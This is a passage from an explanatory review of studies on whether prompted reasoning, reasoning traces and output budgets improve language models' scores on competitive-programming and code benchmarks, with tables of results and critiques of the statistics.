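| Llama 3.1 70B | pass@1 | 16.7 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | pass@100 | 48.9 | 43.5 | 54.1 |

With 100 attempts, the best combinations gained between 3.3 and 9.3 points, and the larger model of each generation gained more than the smaller one. With one attempt, only Llama 3.0 70B improved by more than a fraction of a point. Most of the 63 combinations lowered the score when the model had few attempts.

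For Llama 3.0 8B, pass@1 stayed at about 1.5%, while the number of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts rose from about 20 to about 29 of the 165. The model wrote no more correct programs than before, but they were spread over more problems. The ranking of prompts can even reverse with the number of attempts. For Llama 3.0 70B, the combination that did worst with 100 attempts did slightly better with one attempt than the combination that did best with 100.

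Zheng and colleagues picked the best prompts by their scores on the test problems, which makes the gains look larger than a new user should expect. If all 63 prompts were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest would still lie about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. The same bias makes the worst combination look worse than it is. The researchers also calculated that using the best prompt for each problem would raise Llama 3.1 70B's pass@100 from 54.1% to 63.1%. They present this as an upper bound, since nobody could make that choice without the test results.

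No combination was best for every model and number of attempts. The weak-solution instruction did best with ten or more attempts, and the instruction to double-check the constraints did best on average for a single attempt. Commenting every line helped least, and listing the intermediate variables before coding often made results worse. More reasoning did not reliably help. When Zheng and colleagues added a second reasoning prompt before the code, Llama 3.1 70B's score fell by 2.0 points with three attempts and 3.1 points with 300. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote similar proportions of text in response to the same prompts but improved by different amounts, so the amount of text does not explain the differences.

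### How a good prompt produces a slow program

The weak-solution instruction can also make a model's answer worse. In one problem, the program must divide songs lasting one, two and three minutes between two concerts so that the concerts' lengths differ as little as possible. With this instruction, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a program that tries every combination. Its response correctly described the running time as growing with the cube of the number of songs and mentioned dynamic programming as an improvement, but it kept the slow version on the grounds that the inputs were small enough. Without the added prompts, the model could solve this problem.

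If there is at least one song of each length, no search is needed, because the smallest difference is 0 when the total number of minutes is even and 1 when it is odd. Starting from a naive solution led the model to focus on speeding up a search instead of finding this pattern.

In a second case, the model wrote a program, listed its weaknesses, then rearranged the same algorithm and described the result as faster. In a third, it carefully defined a set of intermediate variables and wrote a program that used almost none of them. All three responses included a chain of thought, but it either led to a poor method or had no effect on the code.

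### GPT-4o, Llama 405B and reasoning only after a failure

Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o and the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, on smaller numbers of attempts because of the cost. They lowered the temperature to 0.2 and measured pass 1@1, a single attempt, and pass 1@3, one submission chosen from three programs. In the last column of the table, the three programs come from one dialogue. The model first answers a direct prompt. If its program fails the sample tests, it sees the failure and receives an instruction to think about correctness and running time. If that program fails too, it receives the weak-solution instruction. The scores are in percent:

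| Model | Direct, 1@1 | Step-by-step, 1@1 | Direct, 1@3 | Step-by-step, 1@3 | Reasoning after a failure, 1@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.0 | 25.5 | 27.6 | 29.0 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.2 | 25.5 | 27.3 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 27.8 | 25.1 | 32.9 | 31.8 | 40.1 |

On a single attempt, step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4o's score by 8.5 points and lowered Llama 3.1 405B's by 2.7. Giving GPT-4o three attempts and a check against the sample tests raised its score without step-by-step prompting by 10.6 points, and step-by-step prompting then added only 1.4. Much of the single-attempt gain could therefore have come from running the program on the examples in the problem statement.

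The direct prompt in this study also allowed some reasoning. It asked for valid code in a marked block but did not forbid text around it, and about 37% of the characters in Llama 3.1 70B's ordinary answers were not code. The study therefore compares a little free-form explanation with a good deal of prompted reasoning.

Reasoning after a failure beat every other approach for all three models. When GPT-4o saw its failed tests and tried again without a reasoning prompt, it scored 23.1%, below the 27.6% it reached with three independent attempts. More detailed feedback, such as the values of variables at each step, brought no consistent improvement for the Llama models. Zheng and colleagues conclude that on problems this hard, models fail because they have the wrong algorithm, not because of small bugs. Because the reasoning prompt comes only after the first program fails, it also can't interfere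 with problems the model solves on its first attempt.

### Whether the gain grows with difficulty

Zheng and colleagues used TACO's difficulty levels to check whether harder problems benefit more. For Llama 3.0 8B, the best combination of prompts raised pass@100 on the very hard problems from 2.1% to 3.9%, or from about four problems to about eight out of 200. The relative gain grew with both difficulty and the number of attempts. Luck could account for part of the difference, because the researchers took the best of 63 combinations and few problems were solved. However, the combination that worked best for this model also helped Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

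Reasoning only after a failure gives a firmer test, because the researchers developed this approach mainly on CodeContests. But they looked at TACO when choosing one of the prompts, so it is not a completely independent check. The pass 1@3 scores for Llama 3.1 70B are below, in percent. The last column is for a fine-tuned version of the model, which the next part describes.

| TACO level | Retries, no reasoning prompt | Retries with reasoning after a failure | Fine-tuned, no reasoning prompt |
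|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 31.6 | 32.3 | 34.1 |
| Medium | 14.2 | 15.0 | 18.0 |
| Medium-hard | 9.5 | 10.8 | 13.0 |
| Hard | 4.4 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Very hard | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

The reasoning prompts raised the score by about one percentage point at every difficulty level. Relative to the starting score, the gain rose steadily from 2% on easy problems to 44% on very hard ones. With 300 programs and 100 submissions, the easy score fell from 60.2% to 59.8% and the very hard score rose from 9.0% to 11.8%. These results suggest that harder problems benefit more, though the model still solves few of them.

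Li and Krishnamachari (2024), in *Evaluating ChatGPT-3.5 Efficiency in Solving Coding Problems of Different Complexity Levels*, asked GPT-3.5 to write pseudocode for LeetCode problems, check it for mistakes and then write a program. The number of test cases passed rose by 29% on easy problems, 19% on medium ones and 14% on hard ones.

Their method makes these gains hard to interpret. They used 30 problems per level and chose 20 of them because GPT-3.5 had failed them badly with the original prompt. At a temperature of 0.7, a second run of the same prompt would probably have passed more tests on those problems too, because some of the first failures were due to chance, but they report no such run. They also measured gains in test cases passed, and a program that passes 60 of 100 tests still fails the problem in a contest.

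### Training on the reasoning that worked

The last column of the TACO table comes from an experiment on whether a model can learn to produce the reasoning that prompts elicit without being prompted. Zheng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B attempt the CodeContests training problems in 200 dialogues per problem, with reasoning prompts after each failed attempt. They kept only dialogues whose final program passed all the tests, which covered 7,238 of the 13,213 problems. They then deleted the reasoning prompts but kept the model's responses. After removing near-duplicates and problems that overlapped with TACO, they trained the model on about 160,000 dialogues that each contained more than one attempt.

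The fine-tuned model did better without a reasoning prompt than the original did with one. On CodeContests, with up to three attempts in a dialogue, the pass 1@3 score was 24.1% for the original model, 27.7% for the original with reasoning prompts and 29.7% for the fine-tuned model. Text made up 50% of the fine-tuned model's answers, up from 37%, though no prompt asked for more. Its programs also varied more from one attempt to the next.

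The written reasoning in the training data accounts for little of this improvement. When Zheng and colleagues removed the reasoning from the dialogues and trained on the code alone, the model scored 29.1%, compared with 29.7% with the reasoning included. Most of the gain came from training on the model's own successful programs and retries. The source of the programs mattered much more than the reasoning. Training on the human solutions in CodeContests lowered the score to 16.6%, perhaps because some of that code is outdated and none of it resembles the model's usual answers.

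The gain also didn't carry over to every benchmark. On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench, the fine-tuned model scored 4.74% and the original 4.77%, both with retries and no reasoning prompt.

### A prompt that demands a proof

A newer study found a much less favourable result for GPT-4o. In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, Jha and Jha (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (released by Anthropic in February 2026) one attempt in Python at each of 315 Codeforces problems, 15 for each combination of seven algorithm types and three difficulty levels. The direct prompt asked for code without explanations. The step-by-step prompt asked for a detailed plan and a mathematical proof of the approach before the code.

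| Model | Direct | Plan and proof first | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 145 of 315 (46.0%) | 116 of 315 (36.8%) | −29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 196 of 315 (62.2%) | 200 of 315 (63.5%) | +4 |

Claude's gain of four problems could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o's loss is probably too large to be due to chance, but it may have several causes, and four features of the design limit what we can conclude from it.

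The step-by-step prompt required a proof. Contestants often trust a greedy rule after testing it on a few cases, and proving it can be much harder than finding it. A model that has to produce a proof may write a false one and then code the method it claimed to prove, as in the invented coin example earlier. Jha and Jha say that GPT-4o often did this on greedy problems, and call the effect "context poisoning". They don't report how many such cases they found. They also didn't test a step-by-step prompt that asks for a plan without a proof, so the study can't show how much of the harm came from the proof and how much from reasoning in general.

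The second limitation is the output budget of 2,048 tokens. Claude often wrote more than 1,000 tokens before it began the program, and its compile errors rose from 9 to 31. Jha and Jha describe this mainly as a failure to follow the formatting instructions, but they acknowledge that the limit cut off some answers, and a program that is cut off will usually not compile. GPT-4o had only six compile errors with the step-by-step prompt, so truncated programs can explain at most a small part of its loss.

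Jha and Jha also ran each program on no more than three public tests, usually the examples in the problem statement, with five seconds for each. Only one of the 630 programs that the two models wrote with the step-by-step prompt exceeded the time limit, but many more would probably have been too slow on the full tests. Under these conditions, a direct prompt can pass by producing a quick brute-force program, and a step-by-step prompt gains nothing from finding an efficient algorithm, which is one of the main things it might do better. Jha and Jha attribute GPT-4o's direct successes on hard mathematics problems to optimised brute force.

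The results for each difficulty level and algorithm type come almost entirely from the step-by-step prompt. With it, GPT-4o solved 61.9% of the easy problems (rated up to 1400), 39.0% of the medium ones and 9.5% of the hard ones (rated above 1900). Claude solved 91.4%, 70.5% and 28.6%. Jha and Jha report no matching scores for the direct prompt, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o lost its 29 problems among the easy ones or the hard ones. The missing scores also undermine their claim that the loss was greatest on greedy problems. GPT-4o solved 28.9% of those with the step-by-step prompt, its lowest score for any type, but greedy problems may have been its weakest type with the direct prompt too.

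The one exception is hard mathematics, where both figures are reported. Of the 15 problems in this group, GPT-4o fell from four solved (27%) to two (13%), while Claude rose from two (13%) to three (20%).

### Why Claude's compiled programs cannot settle the matter

Counting only the programs that compiled might seem fairer, since the output limit probably caused many of Claude's compile errors. With the plan and proof, 200 of the 284 programs that compiled passed (70.4%), compared with 196 of 306 (64.1%) with the direct prompt. On this count, reasoning appears to add 6.3 percentage points.

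Dropping the programs that failed because Claude ran out of tokens creates a selection effect. Claude was most likely to run out on problems that needed a long plan and a long proof, and those are probably harder than average. These problems would drop out of the step-by-step score, but most would stay in the direct score. The step-by-step prompt would then look better even if reasoning had made no difference to the code.

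Comparing both prompts on the same 284 problems would avoid that mismatch, and the published totals imply that the gain from reasoning would be between 1.4 and 12.3 points. The gain is 1.4 points if the direct prompt solved none of the other 31 problems, because all 196 of its successes then fall within the 284 (69.0%). It is 12.3 points if the direct prompt solved all 31, which leaves 165 successes within the 284 (58.1%). Even this comparison would be biased towards reasoning, because it keeps only the problems on which the step-by-step attempt produced a complete program.

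The scores over all 315 problems have no such bias. They measure the effect of the prompt under a 2,048-token limit, and that effect was close to zero for Claude. Measuring the effect of the reasoning itself would require rerunning the 31 failed attempts with a higher limit. If those attempts had matched Claude's 28.6% pass rate on hard problems, its total would have been about 209 problems, or 66%.

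### The disagreement about GPT-4o

Zheng and colleagues found a gain of 8.5 points, while Jha and Jha found a loss of 9.2 points for the same model family on problems from the same collection. The two studies differ in at least four ways that could have affected these results.

The prompts are the most obvious difference. Zheng and colleagues searched through 63 combinations and reported strong ones, while Jha and Jha wrote one prompt and reported its results. Searching many combinations finds prompts that suit the model, but also prompts that scored well on the test set by chance. Zheng and colleagues' results show that a poorly chosen prompt can lower a model's score by several points. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 16.7% to 13.2% at pass@1 with its worst combination. A demand for a mathematical proof, which none of the 63 combinations included, could plausibly be worse.

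The two studies also used different problems. Zheng and colleagues used the CodeContests test set, and GPT-4o solved 17.0% of their problems with the direct prompt. Jha and Jha used the older training set and took a third of their problems from ratings of 1400 or lower, and GPT-4o solved 46.0% with the same type of prompt. GPT-4o has probably seen many of those older problems with their solutions, which would leave written reasoning little to improve.

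The difference in testing shifts the results in the same direction. Zheng and colleagues ran every available test, so a slow program usually failed, while Jha and Jha ran at most three tests.

Jha and Jha's direct prompt forbade any explanation, while Zheng and colleagues' allowed it. A stricter direct prompt is normally a weaker baseline, so Jha and Jha should have found a larger gain from reasoning than Zheng and colleagues did, but they found a loss.

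The demand for a proof and the light testing of old problems most likely explain the loss, but neither study isolates their effects. Running both sets of prompts on both sets of problems, with all the tests, would show which one matters. The gain also shrank from 8.5 points to 1.4 once GPT-4o could write three programs and check them against the examples. The evidence suggests that a well-chosen prompt helps GPT-4o modestly on hard problems, but that a badly chosen one carries a real risk of lowering its score.

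### Prompt styles for a reasoning model

Unlike GPT-4o and the Llama models, which reason at length only when prompted to, GPT-5.5 reasons before it answers regardless of the prompt. Alarifi and Alam (2026) tested it in *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*. They set its reasoning effort to medium and gave it three tasks from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students. The olympiad awards partial credit, so each program received a score from 0 to 100.

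GPT-5.5 rewrote each task in nine styles and solved each version nine times. The styles included a very short version, a formal specification, a checklist, a lesson for a beginner and a challenge to beat other AI solvers. Two came from the planning prompts of 2023. In one, the model had to choose an algorithm, data structures and a target running time before coding, and in the other it had to set out the stages of the computation. It had to keep the planning internal in both, and answer every prompt with code alone.

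The average scores for four of the styles, with the highest average of all nine in bold, were:

| Task | Very short | Challenge to beat other solvers | Plan first | Stages of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner Challenge (2022) | 62.8 | **79.4** | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Message (2024) | 30.6 | **36.3** | 31.5 | 30.0 |
| Migrations (2025) | 23.7 | 26.9 | 26.6 | 21.8 |

A prompt style that phrased the task as direct commands had the highest average on Migrations, 34.2. Neither planning style had the highest average on any of the three tasks.

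Alarifi and Alam tested whether the nine styles differed by more than chance, using a rank-based test that gives little weight to a few extreme runs. The p-values were 0.012 for Prisoner Challenge, 0.029 for Message and 0.53 for Migrations. Because they ran five such tests, including two on tasks that measured speed, they corrected for the greater chance of a false positive. The corrected p-values were 0.048, 0.086 and 1.0, so only the effect on Prisoner Challenge was still significant.

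That one effect does not come from planning. On Prisoner Challenge, the challenge to other solvers had a median score of 80, while the other eight styles all had a median of 65. Each style had only one prompt per task, so the result may depend on GPT-5.5's particular wording. With nine runs per prompt, the study could detect only large differences, so it may have missed a small benefit from planning.

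## Switching a model's reasoning on and off

GPT-5.5 reasons regardless of the prompt, but several open models have a switch that turns off the reasoning trace. Researchers can therefore test the same model on the same problems with and without the trace.

### What the switch changes

Qwen3, a family of open models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025, lets users turn reasoning on or off. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers first trained the model to reason and then fine-tuned it on answers with and without reasoning. The answers without reasoning began with an empty reasoning block. When a user turns reasoning off, the software writes this empty block at the start of the model's reply, and the model goes straight to its answer, as it learned to do in training. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reports that the smaller Qwen3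 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned both modes from the flagship models.

Switching a model's reasoning on and off keeps the weights and the problem statement the same, and changes only whether the reasoning block in the input is already closed. This makes it a cleaner test than comparing two prompts, because a difference in wording alone can move a score by several points. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one is even less clean, because the two have different weights and usually different training data.

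Closing the block does not stop all reasoning. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning off on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest. It solved 24% of them and wrote about 4,060 tokens per answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no reasoning mode, solved 6.7% and wrote about 1,730. The researchers then used another model to classify answers from three Qwen3 models to mathematics and science questions. It detected reasoning in the visible text of 92 to 100% of the answers written with the switch off.

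Something similar probably happens with code. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, for solution code only. With its reasoning off, the model still wrote about 5,000 tokens per LiveCodeBench problem, far more than a contest program needs. Experiments that switch reasoning on and off therefore compare a long trace with a shorter, less organised chain of thought, and sometimes with none.

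Training on reasoning traces can also raise a model's score with reasoning off. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one base model, one only on answers with traces, one only on direct answers and one on a mixture. On 500 mathematics problems, the mixed model solved 86.1% with reasoning on, about the same as the model trained only on traces (86.7%). With reasoning off, it solved 77.4%, compared with 53.1% for the model trained only on direct answers, and its answers were about seven times as long. Comparing a reasoning model's scores with reasoning on and off can therefore understate how much better it is than a model that never learned to reason.

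Using an empty block to switch reasoning off can also overstate the value of a trace. A model that has nearly always written code after a trace has had little practice writing it without one, so it may score lower with an empty block than an equally capable model trained to answer directly. This matters most for models with no official switch. Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, tested such models only with reasoning on, because suppressing it would have created a different condition.

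### Large gains on contest problems, small ones elsewhere

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, ran the broadest on-off comparison on code. They tested seven open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each with an output budget of 32,000 tokens. Each model generated one answer per problem, always taking the most probable token. They turned reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning block.

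The two contest sets were 342 recent LiveCodeBench problems and the 165 test problems of CodeContests. The easier sets were BigCodeBench and EvalPlus, which adds more tests to HumanEval and MBPP. The evaluation also included CRUXEval, where the model reads a short Python function and predicts either its output for a given input or an input that would produce a given output.

Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3-32B's score by 25 percentage points on LiveCodeBench (about 86 more problems solved) and 30 on CodeContests (about 50 more). These gains are too large to be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is at most 3.8 points on LiveCodeBench's 342 problems and 5.5 on CodeContests' 165. The largest single-attempt gain that Zheng and colleagues got from a step-by-step prompt on CodeContests was 8.5 points, though with a different model and much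 shorter reasoning. The CodeContests problems have been public since 2022 and may have been in Qwen3's training data, but the gain is nearly as large on the newer LiveCodeBench problems.

On EvalPlus and BigCodeBench, neither reasoning on nor reasoning off was consistently better across the seven models. On CRUXEval, the three Qwen3 models (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) scored an average of 34 points higher with reasoning on. CRUXEval requires a model to trace a program without running it, which is the kind of serial computation that the theorems about written steps cover.

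The four models from other families gained much less:

- OLMo3-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, did as well or better with reasoning off on several sets.
- Llama-R1-8B, a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, did badly on the contest problems in either mode.
- CodeReason-7B, which NVIDIA trained for code, gained slightly on CodeContests.
- OpenReason-7B, NVIDIA's general reasoning model, hardly changed.

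### When reasoning uses up the output budget

Much of the difference between these models comes from overflow, the o in the earlier formula for the chance of a correct program. Twist and colleagues define it formally. Let B be the output budget in tokens and y the model's output, which consists of a reasoning trace y_r followed by an answer y_a. Overflow occurs when

|y| = B, |y_r| = B and |y_a| = 0

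where the bars denote length in tokens, so the trace alone fills the budget. A program that stops halfway through is a different failure, and is probably what the 2,048-token limit caused for Claude in Jha and Jha's study. A long trace that ends in time doesn't count either.

Overflow was rare on the simple functions of EvalPlus, except for OpenReason-7B, which overflowed on 27.7% of tasks. It was common on LiveCodeBench and CodeContests. For several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half the attempts used all 32,000 tokens without producing an answer, so their scores could not reach 50% however good the reasoning was.

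Long programs are not the main cause of overflow, since models generally overflowed less on BigCodeBench's library-heavy tasks than on the contest problems. Llama-R1-8B and both NVIDIA models overflowed often on the CRUXEval version that asks for an input, where the answer is only a few characters long. Finding an input that produces a given output requires a search, as does finding an algorithm, and a model can keep searching indefinitely.

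Within the Qwen3 family, larger models overflowed much less often on every benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter model overflowed on 21.4% of tasks on average, while the 32-billion-parameter model almost never overflowed on EvalPlus, BigCodeBench or CRUXEval. The larger model may find a solution sooner or be better at stopping.

Most of the overflowing traces had stopped making progress. Twist and colleagues searched each trace for text that repeated itself up to the end, and counted it as a loop only if the repeated stretch was at least 2,000 characters long and contained three full cycles. They found a loop in 94% of the overflows, with rates between 85% and 100% for most models and 62% for OLMo3-7B. Of the traces that used more than 16,000 tokens and still finished, 99% had no loop. A model that always picks its most probable token may be more prone to loops than one that samples at random,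 so these rates may not apply to every setting.

### Asking for brevity or forcing an answer

The simplest remedy for overflow is to ask the model to reason less. Twist and colleagues added one of four instructions to every problem: keep the reasoning brief; use at most 8,000 reasoning tokens; consider only key points such as inputs, outputs and edge cases; or plan first and then solve.

The key-points instruction reduced Qwen3-8B's average overflow rate from 21.4% to 3.6% and left its accuracy about the same. But even with the best instruction for each model, Llama-R1-8B overflowed on more than 34% of tasks and CodeReason-7B on more than 45%. Every instruction made OpenReason-7B overflow more often.

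Qwen3-32B had little overflow to begin with, and it lost 17 to 19 points of accuracy, averaged over all six sets, when told to reason briefly or to give only key points. Its long traces evidently helped. The 8,000-token instruction mostly preserved its accuracy, but models often ignored that limit. Only OLMo3-7B clearly produced fewer long traces in response, with the share over 8,000 tokens falling from 36% to 22%.

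A stricter method, which researchers call budget forcing, sets a limit on how long the model can reason. If the model is still reasoning at the limit, the software closes the reasoning block, and the model has to use the rest of its output budget to answer from whatever it has written. This also ends any loop the model is stuck in. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* notes that Qwen3 can answer from an incomplete trace even though its developers did not explicitly train it to.

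Twist and colleagues tested reasoning limits from 0 to 28,000 tokens in steps of 4,000. For most models, average accuracy rose steeply over the first few thousand reasoning tokens and then levelled off. CodeReason-7B scored almost 20 points higher with a moderate limit than with unlimited reasoning, and Qwen3-8B, OLMo3-7B and Llama-R1-8B also beat their unlimited scores. OpenReason-7B did best on average with no reasoning at all.

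The best reasoning limit depended on difficulty. On CRUXEval, the Qwen3 models gained most from the first few thousand tokens. On the hardest code-writing sets, both larger Qwen3 models and both NVIDIA models generally did better with more reasoning, often up to the largest limits. A low limit that suits short functions would cut off useful reasoning on contest problems.

The researchers chose each model's best limit from its test scores, which probably inflates these gains in the same way as the gains from the best prompts in the study by Zheng and colleagues.

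Ning and colleagues found an even sharper example of reasoning that made code worse. They tested Qwen3.5-9B with a limit of 32,768 output tokens and also with a cap of 16,384 tokens on its reasoning. The scores, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | Problems | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning on, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 167 | 35.9 | 21.6 | 43.7 |
| Codeforces | 366 | 32.8 | 23.5 | 35.2 |

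Reasoning lowered the model's score by 14 points on LiveCodeBench and 9 on Codeforces, although it raised its score on AIME problems from 53.3% to 70.0%. With the cap, the model scored higher with reasoning than with direct answers on both code sets, though only by 2.4 points on Codeforces.

Overflow is the likely cause, but the researchers don't report how often it occurred, and the token counts complicate the explanation. The capped model wrote 17,000 tokens per LiveCodeBench problem, slightly more than the uncapped model's 16,100. A cap can only shorten the trace, so unless the two runs differed in some other way, the visible answers must have grown by more than the traces shrank. The model may have kept reasoning in its visible answer after the software closed the reasoning block.

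### What the extra tokens cost

Any gain from reasoning also has to justify the extra tokens. In experiments by Twist and colleagues, Qwen3-8B wrote about 11,000 tokens per task with reasoning on and 1,900 with it off. A user could make nearly six attempts without reasoning for the same number of tokens, which is useful whenever the problem statement includes examples to check them against. The on-off comparison allows only one attempt in either mode, so it doesn't show whether reasoning or repeated attempts would be the better use of the tokens.

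The researchers calculated the number of tokens used per correct answer. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from about 32,000 with reasoning to 8,100 without, averaged over all six sets. For Llama-R1-8B, forcing an answer at the best limit reduced the number from about 300,000 to 61,000. These averages mix easy and hard tasks, and saving tokens by answering directly doesn't help on a contest problem that a model never solves without reasoning.

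### Five paired runs on shorter functions

Huang, Pang and colleagues studied one model more closely. They ran Qwen3-32B five times with reasoning on and five times with it off, on 866 Python tasks from three sets. HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro extend the basic benchmarks, asking the model to write a function and then a harder one that calls it. BugsInPy contains real bugs from open-source projects, each with tests that a repair must pass. The average results were:

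| Set | Tasks | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Median trace length (tokens) | Runs with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | 164 | 71.1% | 76.5% | 3,318 | 2 of 5 |
| MBPP Pro | 374 | 68.1% | 69.5% | 2,221 | 0 of 5 |
| BugsInPy | 328 | 3.5% | 7.9% | 3,469 | 4 of 5 |

The last column gives p-values from McNemar's test, which suits experiments that run both conditions on the same tasks. The test uses only the tasks that the model solves in exactly one mode, because the others give no evidence about which mode is better. Let b be the number of tasks solved only with reasoning on and c the number solved only with it off. If the switch made no difference, each of these b + c tasks would be equally likely to be in either group. The p-value is the probability that b + c fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as b and c did.

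Suppose reasoning adds nine correct answers on HumanEval Pro, a gain of 5.5 points. If it fixes 12 tasks and breaks 3, p = 0.035. If it fixes 20 and breaks 11, the net gain is the same, but p = 0.15. Comparing only the two averages would not distinguish these cases.

Reasoning raised the HumanEval Pro score in all five runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the average gain was 2.3 to 8.5 points. That interval reflects how much the result varies when the model attempts the same 164 tasks again. McNemar's test is applied to one run at a time, and 164 tasks are often too few for it to detect a five-point gain. On MBPP Pro, the interval was −0.8 to 3.6 points, and reasoning lowered the score in one run. The model used a median of more than 2,000 extra tokens per task there, with no gain that the study could distinguish from chance. The effect was clearest on BugsInPy, but only because reasoning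 raised a very low score, from about 11 bugs fixed to about 26 out of 328.

Longer reasoning traces were not associated with better results across models. On HumanEval Pro, the four reasoning models in the study scored between 76.0% and 77.1%, although Qwen3-32B's median trace was a third longer than any other model's. On MBPP Pro, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 65.7% with reasoning, while Qwen3-32B scored 68.1% without it.

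These tasks are much easier than contest problems because the statement mostly describes what to implement. So they are closer to the easy sets used by Twist and colleagues, where reasoning had no consistent benefit, than to the contest sets, where the same model gained 25 to 30 points. Huang, Pang and colleagues also compressed all their models to four-bit weights to fit them on one processor, which may have changed the traces and the scores.

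### How much of a trace the code needs

In one example, Qwen3-32B had to find the two closest numbers in a list. It wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning before giving a correct 12-line program. The largest part of the reasoning, 2,923 tokens, revised code the model had already drafted. The complete function appeared 211 tokens before the end of the trace.

To see how much of such a trace matters, Huang, Pang and colleagues stored one trace per task from each of the four reasoning models. They kept the first 25%, 50% or 75% of each trace, appended it to the original problem, and had Qwen3-32B write the program with its reasoning off.

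As a baseline, the researchers used programs that Qwen3-32B wrote from the full traces. They did not use the original programs because, for three of the four models, a different model now writes the program, and even Qwen3-32B has to write its answer again in a different mode and with some randomness. Either change could raise or lower the score without any cut. On the two function-writing sets, the baseline scores came within 0.6 points of the original ones.

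The scores below are percentages, averaged over three repetitions of the writing step. The two R1 models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and QwQ-32B is an earlier reasoning model from the Qwen team.

| Set | Source of the trace | Full trace | First 75% | First 50% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | Qwen3-32B | 76.8 | 76.2 | 74.2 | 72.0 |
| HumanEval Pro | QwQ-32B | 79.3 | 77.4 | 76.2 | 72.4 |
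| HumanEval Pro | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.7 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 76.4 |
| HumanEval Pro | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 77.4 | 78.0 | 75.8 | 74.0 |
| MBPP Pro | Qwen3-32B | 70.1 | 69.3 | 69.5 | 67.9 |
| MBPP Pro | QwQ-32B | 67.6 | 67.4 | 66.1 | 68.2 |
| MBPP Pro | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 69.4 | 68.7 | 68.0 | 66.4 |
| MBPP Pro | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 66.0 | 66.0 | 65.0 | 64.9 |

None of the cuts caused a statistically significant loss, and the researchers conclude that about half of each trace can be removed without one. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because seven of the eight scores are lower with half the trace than with all of it. Qwen3-32B solved 71.1% of HumanEval Pro with no trace, 74.2% with the first half of its own trace and 76.8% with all of it, so the second half accounted for nearly half of the gain from reasoning.

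The test had little chance of detecting such a loss. The researchers ran 180 McNemar tests and corrected for multiple comparisons, so no result could be significant unless at least one p-value fell below 0.05/180, or about 0.0003. On HumanEval Pro, a cut would have to break at least 13 tasks and fix none to reach that threshold, a loss of 7.9 points. Reasoning as a whole gained only 5.4 points on that set, so a cut that erased the entire gain could still have produced no significant result.

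Two rules that used the trace's content to decide where to cut it did no better than cutting at a fixed fraction. One stopped when the text began to repeat itself, which rarely happened, and removed only 2 to 6% of the tokens on the function-writing sets. The other stopped soon after the first complete function appeared, though the model does not always submit that version. It removed 31 to 46%, but lowered the score for some models and raised it for others.

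### What the traces contain

Huang, Pang and colleagues divided 104 reasoning traces into 3,943 segments and labelled each by its main purpose. When the task was to write a function, 43.0% of the segments were for choosing or planning an implementation, 34.3% for checking it against examples and edge cases, and 17.1% for working out what the task meant. The traces often moved back and forth between planning and checking. When the task was to fix a bug, the largest share of segments (46.1%) was for locating the fault, and only 4.8% were for checking a proposed repair. Two annotators gave the same label to 69% of the segments. The researchers left out traces longer than 3,000 tokens, so the sample provides little evidence about the long searches that contest problems lead to.

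Halim, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a finer scheme in *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation*, with 15 actions in four phases: gathering requirements, planning, implementing and reflecting. They labelled 1,150 reasoning traces from five models on 230 Python tasks from CoderEval, a set drawn from real projects. Most traces included all four phases. DeepSeek-R1-7B tended to go through them once, in order, while the Qwen models kept going back to compare alternatives and look for edge cases.

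Reasoning hardly changed the results on these tasks. Qwen3-8B solved 29.6% with reasoning and 27.4% without, and Qwen3-14B solved 30.9% with and 30.0% without. Qwen3-1.7B did worse with reasoning, solving 21.3% compared with 24.8% without. Many of the tasks depend on project code that isn't in the prompt, which longer reasoning can't supply.

Testing code inside a reasoning trace is also unreliable, because the model has to work out the expected results itself. In one trace, Qwen3-14B tested a function that converts file sizes to bytes. It calculated 1.5 × 1024³ as 1,990,659,072 instead of the correct 1,610,612,736, and counted the test as passed.

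### Whether a trace predicts correct code

Of the 15 actions, writing test cases had the strongest correlation with correct code, but Halim and colleagues describe even this correlation as weak. It may also exist mostly because the models wrote tests more often for easier tasks. They wrote test cases for 40% of the self-contained tasks and for fewer than 11% of those that depended heavily on other code. Depending on the model, success rates were 29 to 54% on the self-contained tasks and 4 to 13% on tasks that depended on other files in the project.

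The researchers tried to settle this by prompting the models to write thorough unit tests before the code. All five models solved more tasks, but the gains were only one to five tasks out of 230, and the researchers acknowledge that chance could explain them.

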